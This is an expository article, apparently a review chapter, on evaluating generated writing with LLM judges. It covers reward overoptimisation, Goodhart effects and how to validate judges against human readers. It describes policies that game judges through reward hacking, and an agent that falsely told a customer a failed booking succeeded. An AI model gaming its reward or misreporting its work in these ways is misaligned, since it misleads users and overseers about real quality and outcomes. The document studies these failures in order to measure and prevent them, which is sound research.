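$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

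It is the average, over the new policy's texts $y$, of how much more probable each text has become on a logarithmic scale. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For the best of $n$ drafts the usual formula is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which for 16 drafts gives $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.83$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact value. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however many answers the developer draws. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, which is safe to assume for stories.

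Filtering a dataset is the same kind of selection. Keeping the top fraction $f$ of texts moves the distribution by $\log(1/f)$ nats. Under the assumptions above, common choices compare as follows:

| Selection | Rise in the judge's score | Rise in quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Best of 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Keep the top tenth | 2.48 | 1.24 | 2.30 |
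| Best of 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.83 |
| Best of 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

Half of the rise is real in every row because quality and error have equal variance. In general the real share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

which equals the squared correlation between score and quality. It can be very small. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.27 between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores among answers to the same prompt. If the reference scores were true quality, only about 7% of the rise from picking GPT-5's favourite would be real.

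A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. If it is equally noisy and its errors correlate with the first judge's at $r$, it will on average score the winning draft about $1.25 + 1.25r$ points above average. That is the true 1.25 if the errors are unrelated, but about 1.9, or 50% more than the real improvement, if $r$ is 0.5.

Win rates hide the same gap. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ drafts beats a single fresh draft at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, according to the scorer that selected it. For 16 drafts, that limit is 94%. In the example above, a reader who could see true quality would prefer the selected draft only about 83% of the time.

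### When a few errors are enormous

Under these assumptions quality always rises along with the score, only more slowly. That depends on how often the judge makes very large errors.

With normal errors, a score above 10 is a sign of high quality, because quality and error both exceeding 5, though extremely rare, is about ten billion times as likely as error alone exceeding 10. If quality stays normal but the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, extreme errors are much more common. Error alone then exceeds 10 in about one text in a thousand, while quality and error both exceed 5 in only about one in 450 million. Nearly every text that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary one that the judge has greatly overrated.

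Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. When errors are independent of quality and have light tails (meaning that extreme values quickly become rare), stricter selection raises expected quality without limit, provided quality has no ceiling. When the errors have heavy tails and quality does not, the expected quality of the selected texts eventually falls back to that of unselected ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where more optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Which form applies also depends on the tails.

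Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty may not help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A policy can leave nearly all of its outputs unchanged and very occasionally produce a text with an extremely high score, which raises the average reward while barely increasing the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for high-scoring strings of tokens found none that training would have pushed a policy to produce. One test on random tokens was ambiguous. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only two reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and the team acknowledges that the assumption of independent errors probably fails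 in practice.

An LLM judge that marks from 0 to 9 can be wrong by at most 9 points, which rules out the most extreme version of the problem, but a policy can still reach 9 with bad writing. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a conventional reward model and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the starting model. Beyond a certain reward, the win rate fell as the reward kept rising. Capping the reward or flattening it at high values lengthened the period in which they could safely stop training, but they describe reward hacking as "ultimately unavoidable" if training goes on long enough.

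### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this rise and fall. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model while tracking the gold model's score, which rose at first and later fell.

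Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The starting policy scores 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures the true quality gained per unit of distance before losses set in, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the losses grow. Both depend on the size of the small reward model and on its training data. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

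With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best of 16 drafts has a gold score of 0.99, which is already most of the peak score of 1.25, reached at about 1,400 drafts. With 60,000 drafts the gold score falls to 1.16, even though the small model's own score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data on up to 1,000 drafts and then tested it on 60,000, where it held. This is better evidence than a formula fitted after seeing all the data. They attribute part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional failure. Random error like that in the best-of-16 example can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of $\beta$ to extremal failure, in which the policy's answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned from.

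Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$ and so withstood more optimisation. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but they peaked at nearly the same divergence. A KL penalty acted like stopping early. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so 6 nats of best-of-$n$ in one paper can't be compared with 6 nats of reinforcement learning in another. The rise in the training scorer's score is a better basis for comparison, because the two methods looked much more alike on that scale.

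Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's win rates as the measure of quality. Win rates still declined with further optimisation after correcting for length.

More preference data raises the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking the best of many normally distributed answers using $M$ comparisons. They prove that the expected gain in quality, $\Delta$, satisfies

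$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't buy any more quality. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit by less than 40%.

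Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ almost exactly as predicted, although plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so the limit may differ for reinforcement learning.

All of these experiments use a gold model as the standard of quality. They measure how far a policy can exploit the differences between that model and the scorer it is optimised against, so they cannot detect mistakes that both scorers share.

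### A gold judge that was fooled as well

Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might break down for models that were. The experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, which used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, looks like such a case.

Their smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 answers that the gold judge had graded from 0 to 9. The judges that reasoned before grading were also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

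Almost every policy eventually scored close to the maximum with its own training judge. When the training judge didn't reason, the gold judge's grades rose and then collapsed, consistent with Gao and colleagues' curves. A larger training judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak but didn't prevent the decline. A KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of four strengths, and neither did giving the judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt.

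With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. The researchers read more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs, and all of them used its stock form of answer, which judges over-score.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that was not trained on the gold judge's reasoning scored 86.0, and policies trained with it collapsed in the ordinary way. Training a judge to copy the gold judge's reasoning apparently passed on enough of the gold judge's weaknesses for a policy to find them without access to the gold judge.

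GPT-4.1 also overrated the Llama policies on Arena-Hard's second version, although it had no part in the training and compared pairs of answers instead of grading them singly. These are some of its scores, as win rates against a baseline model:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
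| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that grades singly | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

Even with the benchmark's correction for style, the creative writing scores would place an 8-billion-parameter model level with o3 and ahead of Gemini 2.5. Without the correction, the policy trained on comparisons scored 99.2%.

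The result was much weaker for the Qwen policies on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to the different starting models. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than unrelated judges would. Still, one such success shows that a new judge may offer no protection after long training against a similar one.

### Rank the pressure, then discount the score

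Papers rarely give enough information to place them on one of these curves, but their method sections usually allow a rough ranking by how much optimisation the judge has been under. Optimising against a model from the same family as the judge, or one that closely imitates it, counts as optimising against the judge.

| Use of the judge before the final test | Details to look for | How to read a higher score |
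|---|---|---|
| None | The judge appears only in the results | No discount for optimisation, only for the judge's ordinary biases |
| Filtering or best-of-$n$ | The fraction kept, or the value of $n$ | Part of the rise is selected error, about half if quality and error vary equally |
| Rewriting prompts, or labelling preference pairs | The number of revisions or pairs, and who labelled them | The direction may be right, but the size needs an unrelated judge |
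| Short reinforcement learning | The number of steps, and scores during training from a second judge | Credible if both judges' scores rose together and people confirm a sample |
| Long reinforcement learning | Training rewards near their maximum, sudden late gains | Little evidence of quality without human readers, even when the judge is new |

The order is only approximate, since picking the best of 60,000 drafts puts more pressure on a judge than ten steps of reinforcement learning. A judge can also come under pressure without any change to a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge heavily favoured certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of them.

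Tuning can also inflate a judge's agreement with people, as the same project shows. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. Estimates of how much of a rise is real should use the lower figure.

When a paper includes reinforcement learning, the most useful evidence to ask for is a pair of curves showing how two judges score the policy over training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. The size of the gap between the curves means little, because one judge may be more generous, but a fixed bias in either judge can't explain a gap that widens during training. A further check is to count the criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge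 rejects.

Because real judges have many biases at once, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add a known bias to a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so they can identify when the policy starts to exploit it.

Scores from two judges that apply the same rubric can rise together and both be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports cases in which judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy while judges without it preferred the original model. The gains were mostly on criteria that check for the presence of something, such as completeness. At least one judge should therefore evaluate the stories without the rubric.

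For questions with a correct answer, a stronger remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that this cut the false-positive rate of a judge with no reference answer from 72% to 1%. It wouldn't work for the isekai story, because the judge's own version would not show whether another is any good. Judges of mathematics need such precautions too, since *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits judges working from a prompt alone on school-level problems.

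Among the papers on writing, DeepWriter put very little optimisation pressure on its judges, so discounting their scores for it would be a mistake. Lei and colleagues trained with both filtering by WritingBench's critic and rewards from another LLM judge, so the human comparisons are the main evidence. For DeepSeek-R1, tracking a second judge's scores would have been most valuable over the last 400 steps, when DeepSeek used preference-based rewards.

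Some of the optimisation comes with the starting model. A team that fine-tunes an open chatbot on human stories may never use a judge, but the chatbot's developer may have trained it for thousands of steps on judges' preferences. Reporting the gain over the starting model as well as the final score removes much of this inherited advantage. However, the gain can understate the improvement if fine-tuning removes habits that judges overrate.

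## Check the judge against people, and fit the claim to the result

A judge that played no part in training can still measure the wrong thing. If GPT-4o gives a new model's isekai stories higher marks than the old model's, the cause may be better plots or longer paragraphs and tidier formatting. A few hundred reader comparisons can often distinguish between these explanations, and they determine how strong a claim the authors can make.

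### What the score leaves out and what it adds

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level framework from social science. The first level is the background concept, which for good writing is everything people might mean by the term. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, build an instrument that applies the definition, and use the instrument to produce scores. With an LLM judge, the instrument is the model and its prompt.

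Construct validity can fail at either step. The isekai rubric doesn't mention characters, so a story with lifeless characters can get full marks. The judge may also reward length, which isn't in the rubric. Wallach and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often go from the concept to the instrument without defining the concept. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether a judge that ignores characters is making a mistake or following its instructions.

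In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that two LLM judges preferred a model's research questions more often than two experts did. They gave language models the background papers behind a published study and asked for five research questions. In 50 cases, the judges and experts decided which was less obvious, GPT-5.5's best question or the study's actual research question. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 52% of the time. The experts, who didn't know which question was which, preferred it 14% and 38% of the time.

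The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow, often a small variation on one background paper. The novelty rubric didn't cover this, although the judge could detect it. When the researchers asked Gemini directly how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3, it gave GPT-5.5's questions an average of 1.35 and the human ones 0.47. Some of the gap between judges and experts probably has another cause. The judges' figures use the highest-scoring of five model questions, so an error in the model's favour on any of the five can raise its result.

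A judge can also have the right instructions and fail to notice when the quality changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this by editing scientific claims and asking seven judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or layout. Others changed the right answer, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits did so. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on text $x$ and $T$ is an edit, the two quantities of interest are

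$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ for harmless edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that matter}$$

A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, so a high $S$ alone is not evidence that a judge is valid. Chen and colleagues set each judge's threshold to keep $S$ at 0.90 or above. The judges then kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were 12 percentage points better at detecting that a claim covered more cases than at detecting that it sounded more certain. That would be a serious weakness in a judge of honesty, which needs to catch unwarranted confidence.

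The same test is easy to adapt to fiction. A researcher can rename the hero of an isekai story, then separately replace its ending with one from another story. If the judge's score changes as much for the new name as for the wrong ending, the judge isn't measuring plot.

A judge may agree closely with people and still have these problems. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features of two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons. On RewardBench, the shorter answer was the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs. A judge could therefore do better than chance on either set without understanding the answers. Agreement on such a set is weak evidence about what a judge measures, though the human voters weren't necessarily superficial, since good answers may also tend to be longer or better organised.

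### What benchmark authors usually check

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues looked at how often researchers address these questions. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of the articles, 78% defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 17% used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring, and 13% used human ratings.

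The percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. Even so, researchers who cite a benchmark as evidence of "writing quality" can't assume that its creators showed it measures writing quality.

The usual evidence for an LLM judge is that its scores correlate with human ratings. Measurement theorists call this *convergent validity*: different measures of the same thing agree. They also look for *discriminant validity*, which means that measures of different things don't agree too closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats both as the core of construct validity. For example, a judge's plot scores should correlate with readers' ratings of the plot, but not too closely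 with the judge's own fluency scores.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the human ratings are often too inconsistent to validate anything. One example is SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated for fluency from 1 to 5 while viewing five at a time. Three later papers used those ratings to validate LLM judges. One asked the judge to rate fluency from 1 to 3 under a new definition, one kept the original definition but added a reference to "disfluency", a term for a speech problem, and one gave no definition. When people and judges answer such different questions, the correlation between their ratings is hard to interpret. The paper also cites work showing that judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and that a judge's correlation with people can be artificially high when the people are unsure.

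### Agreement on older outputs may not carry over

A team may have good evidence that its judge agreed with readers last year on stories by other models, but a newly trained model is a new context, and Wallach and colleagues warn that validity has to be examined again in each new context. The new model writes different texts, and training may have favoured those the judge overrates, as in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, where even the gold judge gave undeservedly high scores.

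A judge can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's, even when nobody has trained a model against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Youden's $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

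| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma 3's answers | $J$ on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In biology both judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones but did moderately well on Qwen's. Someone who validated a judge on Qwen's biology answers would have badly overestimated how well it could mark Gemma's.

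### How to run the check

The procedure below works for stories, advice or anything else that people can judge by reading.

1. Write down the definition of the quality, and give the human raters and the judge the same instructions.
2. Draw prompts at random from the evaluation, and take the old and the new model's answer to each. Use the version of the new model that the paper reports.
3. Hide which model wrote each text, shuffle the order, and keep the judge's verdicts from the raters.
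4. Have at least three people rate the same texts, and calculate how well they agree with each other.
5. Calculate how well the judge agrees with the people, using the same statistic.
6. Compare the judge's errors on the two models.

Agreement among people is the first thing to measure because it limits how closely a judge can match their labels. For example, Gehrmann's best prompted judge of summaries agreed with the human labels about as often as the human raters agreed with each other.

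The raw percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two raters who choose independently, each giving every verdict as often as before, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the study of research questions, the two experts gave the same verdict on 60% of pairs. Because both usually preferred the human question, they would have agreed on 49% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.2. Between experts and judges, kappa is 0.03 to 0.06, so the judges' verdicts were almost no help in predicting an expert's verdict on a particular pair. Sinhahajari and colleagues' conclusion about the overall direction of preference is better supported by one expert, who preferred the human question 39 times to 7, than by the other, who preferred it 28 times to 19.

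When people agree this little, a better judge won't help. The definition may be too vague, in which case the team can tighten it and repeat the ratings. Or readers may want different things from a story, and then reporting how their opinions divided is more informative than averaging them into one score.

Comparing the judge's errors on the old and new models is the step researchers most often omit, and it bears most directly on whether the new model improved. Suppose a judge gives the old model's stories 7.0 and readers give them 6.5, while the judge gives the new model's stories 8.0 and readers give them 6.8. The judge's scores rise by 1.0 and the readers' by 0.3. The other 0.7 comes from the judge's error, which grows from 0.5 points too high on the old stories to 1.2 points too high on the new ones. The correlation between the judge's and readers' scores across all the stories could be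 excellent and still not reveal this.

For paired comparisons, the equivalent is to measure separately how often the judge picks the new model when readers don't, and how often it fails to pick the new model when they do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the first rate from 30% to 40%, a team needs about 350 pairs in which readers didn't pick the new model from before the rise, and another 350 from after it.

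### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a judge prefers the new model in 60% of pairs. The team has readers choose between the two stories in a sample of those pairs, without allowing ties, and finds that the judge picks the new model in 85% of the pairs where readers do and in 30% of the pairs where they don't. Let $p$ be the judge's win rate, $a$ and $b$ those two percentages, and $\theta$ the share of pairs in which readers prefer the new model. The judge's verdicts for the new model come from both groups of pairs:

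$$p = a\,\theta + b\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.60-0.30}{0.85-0.30} = 0.545$$

Readers therefore prefer the new model in 54.5% of pairs. We can check this with 1,000 pairs. Readers would prefer the new model in 545 of them, and the judge would agree in about 464 of those. The judge would also pick it in about 136 of the other 455, for a total of about 600.

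Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Fiedler notes that it also applies to win rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator.

The answer depends heavily on $b$, the judge's tendency to pick the new model when readers don't. All three rows below start from the same 60% win rate:

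| Judge picks the new model when readers do | Judge picks it when readers don't | Readers prefer the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 66.7% |
| 85% | 30% | 54.5% |
| 85% | 40% | 44.4% |

A judge that errs 20% of the time in each direction is noisy but impartial, and the raw win rate understates the new model's lead. With $a$ at 85%, the lead disappears once $b$ reaches 35%. If training raises $b$ from 30% to 40% because the new model has learned a style that the judge overrates, readers prefer the new model in only 44% of pairs, and the conclusion reverses. A team that reused the $b$ it measured on an earlier version would still report 54.5%.

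Lee and colleagues show that reusing error rates is safe when the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is actually good, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler's biology results show that this condition can fail. When Fiedler corrected the biology comparison using the same error rates for both models, one estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because $a$ and $b$ are estimates. Suppose the judge has compared 1,000 pairs, and readers have rated 200 more, with 100 in each group. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval from roughly 43% to 66%, which is too wide to show which model readers prefer. To exclude 50%, the team would need about 10,000 judged pairs and 1,200 rated ones. If it used only the readers' choices, about 460 rated pairs would be enough.

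A judge this inaccurate is a poor substitute for readers, but it can still help. Prediction-powered inference starts with the readers' average on the pairs they rated, then adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on those pairs differ from its verdicts on the rest. In this example, it would reduce the number of rated pairs needed from 460 to about 320, provided the judge had compared many thousands. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method stayed reliable where the correction with shared error rates did not. As a safeguard, it requires fresh ratings for each model evaluated, which adds expense.

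### A study that validated its judge

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used LLM judges for both reward and evaluation, then checked the evaluation judge against people. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. A small Llama model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be, and GPT-4.1 mini scored how harmful each response was.

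The three researchers rated 150 responses, 50 from each of three settings, on a scale from 1 to 5. They couldn't see which model had written a response, at what point in training, or what score the judge had given it. To compare the judge fairly with a person, for each researcher they averaged the other two researchers' ratings and measured how well that researcher and the judge each matched the average.

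Their main statistic was *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The judge scored 0.786 and the held-out researchers 0.807, so the judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. The judge did slightly better on rank correlation, which ignores the absolute level of the scores, with 0.831 against the researchers' 0.822.

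The results for the separate settings are less even:

| Setting | Alpha, researcher | Alpha, judge | Mean harm, researchers | Mean harm, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot | 0.723 | 0.680 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| General advice | 0.796 | 0.640 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Political questions | 0.767 | 0.844 | nearly equal | nearly equal |

The judge ranked the advice well but consistently rated it as less harmful than people did. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that their check supports using the judge to track relative changes in harm during training, but that its absolute scores should not be used to measure how safe the responses are. They also point out that combining the settings raises alpha, because a wider spread of scores makes chance disagreement larger.

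Even the claim about relative changes depends on an assumption that the check didn't test. The study's main measure is the difference in harm between users who wanted encouragement and users who didn't, and Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a constant error cancels out of it. But 142 of the 150 rated responses were to users who wanted encouragement, so the ratings can't be used to tell whether the error was the same for the others. The error for the others was probably smaller, because a harmless response is already near the bottom of the scale and the judge can't underrate it by much. In that case the judge understated the difference, and the finding that models exploited some users would be conservative.

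Each model also received only about 14 ratings, too few to tell whether the judge's errors differed between models or grew during training. The study's authors did the rating themselves, and they knew its hypotheses, though they couldn't see the scores. They checked the reward judge only against another language model, not against people, and the two agreed poorly.

### Errors that overall agreement hides

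A single agreement figure gives the same weight to a judge's mistake whether it fails good work or passes bad work, although the second is often much worse. Passing bad work may put a faulty model into use, while failing good work may waste somebody's afternoon. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that pass failed tasks in simulated customer service, where a program can check the final state of a database to see whether an AI agent did what the customer asked.

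Fifty-two of the 62 test runs had failed, but a 7-billion-parameter judge with a general rubric passed 9 of those. In one of the 9, the booking system had rejected the payment, but the agent told the customer that the flight was "successfully booked". The judge gave the run a high score, apparently because the closing message sounded confident.

The judge agreed with the database on 73% of runs, less than the 84% it would have reached by failing every run. It passed 20% of the successful runs and 17% of the failed ones, so a pass was almost no evidence of success. Its $J$ was about 0.03. Correcting a success rate means dividing by $J$, so an error of one percentage point in the judge's pass rate would move the corrected estimate by more than 30 percentage points.

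Quinn and colleagues then had a language model revise the rubric after seeing cases where the judge had been wrong. With the new rubric, the judge passed 6 of the 52 failures instead of 9. That is a third fewer, though they describe it as about half as many, and a difference of three runs could easily be luck. On a second test, which involved online shopping, the number fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The improvement is therefore uncertain, and a larger judge might have done better with either rubric. The study is more useful for showing that researchers should report how often a judge passes work that people or a program would fail, separately for the old and the new model.

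### A ladder of claims

The wording of a result should match the evidence behind it. The table lists claims about story writing from weakest to strongest. The figures in the example sentences are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| This judge scores it higher | Both models' answers to the same prompts, an error range, and the number of versions the team tried | "GPT-4o preferred the new model's story on 60% of 1,000 prompts (95% interval 57% to 63%). We tested three versions." |
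| Other judges do too | Unrelated judges that the team kept out of training | "Two judges from other companies, which we did not use in training, also preferred the new model." |
| Readers prefer it | Blind ratings of both models' texts, or a win rate corrected with error rates measured on these two models | "Readers who did not know the source preferred the new model's story in 56% of 800 pairs (95% interval 53% to 59%)." |
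| It is better in a particular respect | A definition written in advance, raters who agree about it, and a check that length and formatting do not explain the gain | "Readers found that the ending followed from the plot in 71% of the new model's stories and 58% of the old model's, at similar lengths." |
| The quality improved | Gains in each main part of the quality, on new prompts and with different readers, plus evidence that does not depend on ratings | "The new model writes better short stories. Two groups of readers preferred them, rated plot and character higher, and finished more of them." |

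DeepWriter provides no evidence that its method improves underlying reasoning, so that claim belongs near the bottom of the table. Jia and colleagues can say that readers preferred Writing-R1 to the model it started from, but they should mention in the same sentence that most comparisons were ties.

For some qualities, reader preference doesn't reliably support the stronger claims. Raters in a blind comparison might prefer a model trained for honesty because it sounds candid, and mark down a more honest model for admitting what it doesn't know. Their judgments can support a claim about honesty only if they can check it, for example against the facts the model was asked about or a record of what it had been told. With that information, a paper could report: "Raters with access to the source documents found an unsupported statement in 9% of the new model's answers and 16% of the old model's."

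## Choose an evaluation that training has not shaped

Few teams can run every check that a strong claim about writing would need. A check is most useful when its errors differ from those of the judge, filter or ratings that shaped the model.

### What the options cost and miss

Blind comparison by ordinary readers suits most papers on stories, because claims about good writing are usually claims about what readers would think. Readers don't share a language model's blind spots, unless they copy a chatbot's answer. They are a less independent check if developers trained the model on ratings from similar readers, because the model may have learned what impresses people who read quickly.

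Expert readers notice more. For example, the experts in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study found a model's research questions too narrow. But experts are expensive, often disagree, and may dislike stories that most people enjoy.

An evaluation can measure what readers do, such as whether they finish a story or come back for another. Headings and confident phrasing probably affect this behaviour less than they affect a judge's score, but a cliffhanger can keep people reading a bad story. A developer that has trained on engagement data has also already optimised for it.

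Some parts of quality can be checked with little reliance on taste. A program can count repeated phrases, and a person can check whether a character who dies on page one is talking on page three. These checks find only errors. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which annotators marked errors in translations and then scored them out of 100. Surprisingly, literary texts got the highest scores. These texts may have been easier, since the organisers hadn't selected them for difficulty. It may also be that annotators looking for errors give high marks to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice.

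| Evaluation | Independence from a judge used in training | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison by ordinary readers | High | About ten pairs of short stories an hour | Faults that need close reading or outside facts |
| Expert readers | High | Several times as much per pair | What ordinary readers enjoy |
| Outcomes in use | High, if training ignored them | Needs a working product and many users | Why people kept reading |
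| Checkable parts of the quality | High, if no reward or filter used the same check | Almost nothing for a program | Everything outside the check |
| A judge from another family, with another rubric | Partial | A few dollars | Mistakes that most language models make |
| A panel of judges | Partial, and extra judges add little | A few dollars per judge | Mistakes that most of the panel makes |

### Why a second judge is only partly independent

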